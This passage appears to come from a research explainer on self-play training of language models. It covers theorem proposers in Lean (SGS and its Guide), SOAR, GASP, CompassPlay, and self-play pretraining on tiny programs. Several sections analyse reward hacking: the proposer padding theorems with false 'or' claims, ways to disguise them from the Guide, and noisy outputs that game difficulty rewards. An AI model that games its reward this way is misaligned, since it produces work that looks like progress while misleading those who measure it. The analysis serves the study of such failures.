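The difficulty term is Absolute Zero's reward, 1 minus the solve rate or 0 if every attempt fails, with one change: the 30% of theorems with the highest solve rates in the round also earn 0. The Guide rates three things: relevance to the target from 0 to 5, redundancy as 1 if the theorem has unnecessary assumptions and 0 if not, and the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Then

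Guide's score = 0 if complexity is 3 or 4

Guide's score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy) otherwise

| Theorem | Relevance | Complexity | Redundancy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very useful for the target, clearly stated | 5 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Possibly useful, two-part conclusion, unnecessary assumption | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Unrelated to the target, clearly stated | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
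| Very useful, but several unrelated claims joined by "or" | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The rubric is much harder on tangled conclusions than on irrelevance. A clear theorem on the wrong subject still gets half marks.

The Guide had more help than the name "self-guided" suggests. Bailey and colleagues wrote the rubric after a long test run in which they read the proposer's theorems, looked for flaws and told the Guide to penalize them. They also trained the Guide on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini, because the original model gave its scores in a readable format only 55% of the time.

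### How "or" earns a reward

Suppose the proposer writes a theorem stating that for every positive whole number n, at least one of these claims is true:

- n² + n + 41 is prime, or
- n³ + 2n is divisible by 3, or
- 2ⁿ is greater than n⁵, or
- n² + 1 is divisible by 7.

Proving one part of an "or" statement proves the whole statement. The second claim is true for every n and has a short proof, since n³ + 2n equals (n − 1)n(n + 1) + 3n, and one of any three consecutive integers is divisible by 3. The other claims fail for some n, though the first looks promising because it holds up to n = 39.

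Suppose also that the solver picks one claim at random and succeeds only if it picks the second. The table shows how the average difficulty reward over eight attempts changes with the number of claims, ignoring the 30% rule.

| Claims joined by "or" | Solve rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (only the true one) | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.65 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 0.53 |

The proposer can reach the ideal difficulty without any new mathematics by adding false claims to an easy fact. The solver then practices spotting the easy claim, which doesn't help with a target that contains only one claim.

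A validity check can't stop this. *Skill Self-Play* (2026), for example, describes a system that rewards the proposer only for soundly constructed tasks, but the theorem above is soundly constructed, and Lean would accept its proof.

The real proposer did much the same when Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide. Fewer than 10% of the targets have "or" in their conclusions, but the share among the proposer's theorems rose to over 80% by one of the paper's descriptions and nearly 100% by another. The proposer's conclusions also grew to almost ten times the length of the targets' conclusions. The collapse came after about 4 million proof attempts, or roughly 100 rounds, so a shorter experiment would have missed it. The proposer also began to produce far more theorems that the solver could prove, but these did not help the solver solve more targets.

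With the Guide, the share of "or" theorems and the length of conclusions stayed close to those of the targets. This shows that the proposer followed the rubric, which gives such theorems zero. The number of solved targets is better evidence of whether the rubric helped the solver.

### Removing the parts one at a time

Bailey and colleagues counted a target as solved if the solver had proved it at least once during training. They fitted a curve to this count and extended it to estimate the share of targets that each method would eventually solve. The baseline was ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone.

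| Version | Estimated limit or ranking | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Full SGS | 67.1% | Theorems stayed short and relevant |
| No Guide | 65.5% | "Or" theorems took over |
| Proposer never trained | Below "No Guide", above the baseline | The solver used up the proposer's theorems |
| No target and no Guide | No better than the baseline | Hard theorems that did not help with the targets |

Showing the proposer an unsolved target problem made the largest difference. The last version and the "No Guide" version had the same difficulty reward and differed mainly in whether the proposer saw such a problem. Without one, it wrote plenty of theorems of suitable difficulty, but they did not help the solver with the target problems.

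A frozen proposer can't learn to game its reward, but its theorems also did not get harder as the solver improved. Fewer of them were useful each round, and training gradually turned into ordinary reinforcement learning. The version with the gamed reward still beat the frozen one, so adapting to the solver did more good than the proposer's later "or" theorems did harm, at least on this measure. However, the measure can't register a decline because a target stays solved after one success, so progress from the first 100 rounds would count even if the solver had later become worse.

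In another test, the solver's training caused the failure. The researchers replaced the solver's learning rule with CISPO, which, like GRPO, compares attempts at the same problem. The solver's answers soon became nearly uniform, so it solved most problems either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it had nothing to learn from, and the system did no better than CISPO without a proposer. With the usual rule, the answers stayed varied and the proposer kept learning. Self-play can therefore stall even if the proposer's reward is well designed.

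### How much the Guide adds

The Guide raised the estimated limit by only 1.6 percentage points. Bailey and colleagues refitted the main run's curve 100 times, each time with a random half of the data. The limit varied with a standard deviation of 1.1%, and they advise caution about differences smaller than that. But the Guide's effect is the difference between two estimates. If each varies independently with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the difference has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, as large as the effect itself. Leaving out the last 30% of the main run also lowered its estimated limit by 1.6%. Neither check shows how much the limit would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

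The Guide probably helped, though by an uncertain amount. The evidence includes the estimate and the fact that the version with the Guide was ahead at every point in training. The benefit might grow in longer runs, because the version without the Guide had only recently collapsed.

SGS has a clearer advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning, with an estimated limit 7% higher. Ordinary training left 1,346 targets unsolved after 4 million attempts, and SGS solved almost 10% of them in 8 million. Even if SGS also solved every target that ordinary training had solved, its total would be about 64%, so the 67.1% is a forecast.

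After 6.3 million attempts, SGS had solved more targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2. The larger model had only four attempts at each target, while the smaller model used in SGS had more than a thousand.

SGS also overtook STP after about 1 million attempts. STP trains its solver with a different rule, which did slightly worse in the baseline tests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Guide.

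Bailey and colleagues also looked at the last 300 targets that SGS solved. As the solver got closer to solving a target, it trained on more of the theorems written for that target. We would expect this if the theorems helped, but it would also happen if the solver was improving at that kind of problem for other reasons, since it could then prove more of the related theorems.

### Paying for measured progress

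The most direct defence against useless tasks is to reward the proposer for the solver's improvement on real problems. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, did this with a system called SOAR and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They collected competition mathematics problems that the model had failed in all of 128 attempts. The proposer never sees these problems. It writes sets of 64 questions with answers, and for each set the system trains a copy of the solver for ten steps and tests it:

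reward = accuracy on sampled hard problems after training − accuracy before

The solver then returns to its earlier state. If the average reward over three rounds exceeds one percentage point, the system keeps the best of the newly trained copies and measures later progress from that copy.

An "or" theorem would earn no reward under this rule unless practising it helped with the hard problems. Students trained only on hard problems from the MATH collection solved 9.6% of unseen ones within 32 attempts. Adding the questions from SOAR's successful rounds raised that rate by 9.3 points, while using four times as many attempts in ordinary training raised it by only 2.8 points.

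Sundaram and colleagues also trained three proposers with a learnability reward. One wrote questions that led to little or no progress on any of the three problem collections. The learnability proposers' questions were also much less varied, with a Vendi score of 10.8, compared with 34.9 for the untrained model and at least 32.0 for proposers rewarded for progress.

A Claude model judged that 63% of the questions from SOAR's successful rounds were well-posed, but that only 32.8% came with a fully correct answer. The learnability proposers' answers were correct 55% of the time, yet their questions were less useful. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that a coherent question matters more than a correct answer when a model is stuck. This may not contradict R-Zero, where wrong labels did damage, because SOAR's students practised on at most a few hundred generated questions and also trained on real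 problems with correct answers.

Measuring progress for use as a reward takes a lot of computation, and the results are noisy. Each test uses 64 hard problems, of which the solver typically gets only one or two right, so a single lucky answer raises the accuracy by 1.6 points. SOAR reduces this noise by averaging over several copies of the solver, which takes more computation. Curious agents rewarded for learning progress also had to estimate small changes from noisy results.

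*CompassPlay* avoids training separate copies of the solver by checking whether training on a new task would change the solver in the same direction as training on a reference problem. Once a novelty term had reduced copying, it matched the number of Lean problems solved after 150 rounds of training with a difficulty reward, using 40% fewer GPU-hours.

### Goals without a reward for reaching them

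A system can also use real problems to guide the proposer without measuring progress on them. *GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) uses 146 programming problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had never solved, even after ordinary reinforcement learning. The proposer reads one of these "goalposts" and writes an easier version, which the system accepts if the solver succeeds 30% to 70% of the time. The proposer then sees only the easier version and writes a harder variant, which the system accepts if the solver succeeds 10% to 50% of the time. The proposer's reward depends on the solve rate, peaking at 50% for the easier question and 10% for the harder one, and does not depend on whether the solver can solve the goalpost.

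Over three training runs, the solver solved 11 of the 146 goalposts at least once in 100 attempts. It often solved a goalpost at one stage of training and failed it at the next. A published Absolute Zero model solved none, though Jana and colleagues tested only one version of it, but many training stages of their own model. When the proposer wrote only hard questions, without the easier step, the solver solved two goalposts.

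GASP solved 33.7% of 216 other programming problems within 20 attempts, compared with 31.2% for Absolute Zero. This gap may overstate GASP's advantage, because the researchers used those same problems to pick the best stage of each GASP run.

Jana and colleagues noticed a milder form of the problem in SGS. When asked for a harder question, the proposer often just added constraints, and it tended to reuse the original problem's story instead of its underlying idea. Their runs lasted only about 50 rounds, so they don't show whether the problem would have worsened. They suggest a reward from a model acting as judge, which is the kind of reward the Guide provides, since models can often judge a stepping stone better than they can write one.

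### Could the Guide itself be gamed?

A proposer might learn to fool the Guide, as the answering model in Zhou's experiments learned to fool its judge. The Guide is harder to exploit than that judge, because its score counts only when the solver has also proved the theorem in Lean. But Lean does not check relevance or clarity, so only the Guide assesses them.

The four-part theorem could also be rewritten to hide its "or". The largest of four numbers is at least zero exactly when at least one of them is, and the product of four numbers is zero exactly when at least one of them is zero. Both versions look like a single clear statement, so a Guide that looks for "or" might give them a high score. Bailey and colleagues report no such rewrites, but counting "or" theorems and measuring their length would not reveal them. The Guide's scores started high and stayed high, which could happen whether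 the theorems were good or exploited gaps in its scoring. The steady rise in solved targets is better evidence that the theorems remained useful.

Bailey and colleagues expect that a frozen Guide will not be enough for the hardest problems, because the stepping stones that are useful change as the solver improves. They propose training the Guide to favour theorems whose targets are solved soon afterwards. Such a Guide could learn to reject a trick once the trick stopped leading to solved targets, and Lean would confirm each solution.

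However, a trained Guide would have few examples to learn from. In an average round, SGS solved fewer than one of the targets that ordinary training never solved. A theorem may also come just before a solution without having contributed to it. The Guide could therefore learn to reward whatever the proposer wrote for targets that were about to be solved anyway, and the proposer would then write more of it.

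## Pretraining on self-written programs without rewarding random bytes

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) applies self-play to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Unlike SOAR and SGS, which start from trained language models and steer the proposer with real problems, it starts both the proposer and the solver from random weights and uses no real problems to steer the proposer. The proposer writes short programs, a simple simulated machine runs them, and the solver learns to predict the output one byte at a time.

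### Programs that always run

The machine has a row of memory cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and a pointer to one of them. Its language is a variant of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language with eight instructions:

- `<` and `>` move the pointer.
- `+` and `-` change the current cell by 1.
- `[` and `]` repeat whatever is between them until the current cell is 0.
- `.` prints the current cell, and `,` fills it with a random byte.

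Ten more characters abbreviate common combinations, such as clearing a cell. The program `+[.++]` raises a cell to 1, then keeps printing it and adding 2, so its output is 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on.

Any string of these characters runs, because the machine ignores unmatched brackets and both the memory and the numbers wrap around. A step limit stops endless loops. Absolute Zero had to reject programs that crashed, but these programs never crash.

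Absolute Zero also banned random numbers, but Cowsik and colleagues kept the random instruction because it lets one program produce many related sequences. One program from their training runs reads a random byte x and prints x, x, 2x, 3x, 5x and so on, a Fibonacci sequence with a different start each time. But the instruction also lets the proposer write programs that print only random bytes.

### Noise as a shortcut to difficulty

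The solver's loss is measured in bits per byte. It is 0 if the solver is certain of every byte and right, and 8 if it considers all 256 values equally likely. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the proposer for outputs that the solver predicts badly. These three programs show the problem:

| Program | Output | Loss for a solver that knows the program |
|---|---|---|
| `+[.++]` | 1, 3, 5, 7, … | 0 |
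| `+[.>,.<++]` | 1, random, 3, random, 5, … | 4 |
| `+[>,.<]` | Random bytes only | 8 |

The second program counts the same odd numbers as the first, so it contains no new pattern, but half of its bytes stay unpredictable however long the solver trains. A proposer rewarded for difficulty can always earn more by adding random bytes, much as curious agents earned reward from watching a noisy television. Rewarding medium difficulty would not help, because the second program stays at 4 bits, halfway up the scale. Cowsik and colleagues rejected the difficulty reward for this reason. They did not include it in their published comparison of rewards, so the comparison doesn't show how much harm it would have done.

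### A reward for continuing what the solver has learned

Training on a program's output would push each of the solver's parameters up or down. This push is the gradient of the loss with its sign reversed. The reward compares it with how the parameters have moved over the second half of training so far, for example since round 500 if training is now at round 1,000:

reward = | sum over all parameters of (weight × push × recent movement) |

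Patterns that many programs share should move the solver in the same direction with each update, while random bytes move it in a different direction each time. If every update moves the solver one unit in a fixed direction and one unit in a random direction, then after 500 updates it has moved 500 units in the fixed direction, but the random steps add up to a net distance of only about 22 units.

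The weights come from AdamW, a widely used training algorithm that takes smaller steps for parameters whose gradients have been large:

weight = learning rate ÷ √(running average of the parameter's squared gradients)

Multiplying by these weights is called preconditioning. Suppose the solver has only two parameters. They have recently moved by 2 and 1, and their weights are 0.5 and 0.1. The second weight is small because noise has pushed that parameter back and forth.

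| Output | Push | Weighted sum | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered sequence | (0.02, 0.01) | 0.5 × 0.02 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 1 | 0.02 |
| Random bytes | (0.2, −3) | 0.5 × 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 × 1 | 0.1 |
| Partly learned sequence | (3, 1) | 0.5 × 3 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 × 1 | 3.1 |

The mastered sequence earns almost nothing because the solver has little left to correct. The random bytes push about as hard as the partly learned sequence, but mostly on a parameter that has a low weight. Without the weights, the partly learned sequence would earn 7 and the random bytes 2.6, so its advantage would be much smaller.

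*Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) provides separate evidence that the training algorithm matters. Its method rewards a text generator according to how the text would affect another model's training. The method worked when that effect was calculated for Adam, a close relative of AdamW, but failed when it was calculated for plain gradient descent. Cowsik and colleagues also say the weights were important, but their results table has no run without them.

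Because of the absolute value, an output with a push of (−3, −1) also earns 3.1, although training on it would undo recent learning. Such an output might help the solver recover something it has forgotten. Random bytes also still earn a little, because the absolute value stops their small positive and negative sums from cancelling out.

### What changing the reward did

Cowsik and colleagues tested variants of the reward on models with 1 million parameters. The table shows the solver's loss on web text it had never trained on. Each figure combines the predictions of four training runs, except the figure for the realized fall in loss, which combines three.

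| Reward | Loss on text, bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Chosen reward | 5.34 |
| Without the absolute value | 5.06 |
| Rewards shuffled among the programs | 5.96 |
| Movement over the last update only | 6.39 |
| Realized fall in loss | 7.40 |
| No proposer, uniformly random programs | 7.75 |
| Sign reversed | 10.62 |

With the sign reversed, the solver did worse than a model that assigns every byte equal probability, which would score 8. Training had made the solver assign high probability to wrong bytes. Dropping the absolute value improved the result on text, but the chosen reward did better on eight of the ten test sets, which also included images, sound and DNA.

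In the most informative control, the proposer trained on shuffled rewards, so each program's reward came from another program. This kept about three quarters of the improvement over uniformly random programs on text, but only 37% on images. Much of the benefit on text therefore didn't depend on rewarding the right programs. Replaying and copying earlier programs may account for some of it, but no run tests this separately.

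### Why the realized fall in loss did badly

The most direct measure of progress in the table is how much the loss on the same output actually falls after an update. Using it gave results that were unstable and only slightly better than with random programs. One of the four runs stopped early, so the researchers left it out. The other three reached losses of 7.0, 9.8 and 12.3 on text.

Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, had already found a bias in this measure. For small steps of plain gradient descent, they showed that

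average fall in loss on the training example = true progress + learning rate × variance of the gradient

The second term favours noisy tasks, so the coin lamp could seem to show progress. Testing on a fresh example of the same task removes this bias but makes the estimate noisier. Running a program with random input a second time would provide a fresh example, but Cowsik and colleagues do not report trying this.

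The bias may not be the main cause, because each update covers a large pool of programs and a single program has little effect on its own loss. The short time span is another likely cause, because the effect of one update on a program's loss depends heavily on which other programs were in the pool. The version that used movement over only the last update was also unstable, with two runs near 6.5 and two above 10.5.

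Cowsik and colleagues conclude that the gradient gives more useful information than the realized difference. However, the realized version also lacked the weights, the absolute value and the long window, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

Graves and colleagues used the same measure to choose among fixed sets of tasks, such as 20 kinds of question about short stories, and found it the most consistent signal for ordinary training. With a fixed set, a biased measure can only favour some of the existing tasks, whereas a proposer can write new programs that exploit the bias. Graves and colleagues also tried rewarding the squared size of the gradient. This did much worse than choosing tasks evenly when the task was copying sequences, which suggests that the gradient's direction matters as well as its size.

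The poor result is therefore evidence against measuring progress after one update on the same output, but weaker evidence against longer tests on other problems, such as the one Sundaram and colleagues used in SOAR. Such tests can also fail, though. *CompassPlay* reran SOAR, and after 109 GPU-hours of training the model's coding score had fallen from 46.6% to 42.2%. Each round produced only two to four different reward values for 256 tasks, so the proposer learned little about which tasks had helped. This was a single run that departed from the original recipe in five ways.

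### Alignment with outside problems

A proposer's reward can also compare the update a task gives the solver with a gradient from data outside the training loop. In its coding experiments, *CompassPlay* uses the gradient on 32 human-written mathematics problems with solutions, which the proposer never sees. The solver trains only on programming puzzles. Compared with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward, this reward raised average scores over three runs by 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics. The mathematics gain is uncertain because those scores varied by 2.9 points between runs.

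*CompassPlay* uses the cosine between the two gradients, which ignores their sizes. In a test with one run of each version, using the plain inner product instead lowered the coding score by 2.3 points late in training. *Socratic-SWE* (2026), which generates software repair tasks, also uses a cosine, with a gradient from validation tasks. Cowsik and colleagues keep the gradient's size, so an output with a larger gradient can get a higher reward without being better aligned.

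Their reward needs no outside problems, but it doesn't measure whether the solver's recent learning was useful for anything else. If the solver has spent many rounds learning an unimportant pattern, programs that continue in that direction will earn reward until the solver masters it. The window moves forward as training continues, so early mistakes eventually stop affecting the reward.

### Keeping the programs varied

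In each round, the solver trains on new programs from the proposer, slightly changed versions of earlier programs, and exact repeats. The system picks the repeats at random from all earlier rounds, regardless of the reward they earned, and runs them with new random input. This helps keep both models from forgetting old patterns. The proposer also trains to imitate programs in the pool, with more weight on those that earned more reward.

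Each mutation inserts, deletes or replaces a single character in a program from an archive. The archive sorts programs into up to 36 niches, based on nine levels of loop nesting and four ranges of length, and keeps the eight highest-scoring programs in each. When choosing a program to mutate, the system gives every occupied niche an equal chance. A rare program with deeply nested loops can therefore survive even if simpler programs score higher.

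Stored rewards shrink by 3% per round, halving in about 23 rounds, so programs that suit the current solver replace old ones. A penalty also discourages the proposer from moving too far from writing characters uniformly at random.

The niches describe a program's form, so two programs in different niches can print the same bytes. Padding a program with pointless instructions could move it to another niche, but the archive, unlike a novelty reward, does not directly reward the proposer for doing this. In the comparison of rewards, every setup with a proposer also used the archive, so the comparison does not show how much the archive contributed.

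Other evidence suggests that the proposer did not just repeat itself. Cowsik and colleagues trained new solvers on equal numbers of programs drawn from shorter or longer stretches of the proposer's training. Programs from longer stretches contained more learnable structure, and solvers trained on them were better at predicting text, sound and images. By round 512, the proposer had also found Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences, none of which appeared among 164 million uniformly random programs.

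### How far the results reach

In larger experiments, the solver's loss on text, images and sound fell predictably as the researchers used more computing power. The loss fell much more slowly when they trained on uniformly random programs. Training on strings from randomly generated grammars worked better than self-play for text and code, but worse for images, music and speech.

Self-play also sped up later training. A model that began with self-play needed 320 million bytes of real sound recordings to finish learning, compared with 496 million for one that began with random weights. By then, the difference in loss had narrowed considerably. These figures don't include the self-play itself.

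All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters and could read about 4,000 bytes at a time. They never trained on natural data during self-play, but the researchers used the average loss on web text and DNA to choose learning rates, batch sizes and the strength of the proposer's penalty, so the text results are not a fully independent test. The researchers also chose the reward after trying several at small scale, and it may not be the best one for larger models. They suggest that scaling up may require a more expressive programming language, with reusable parts that develop alongside the proposer.
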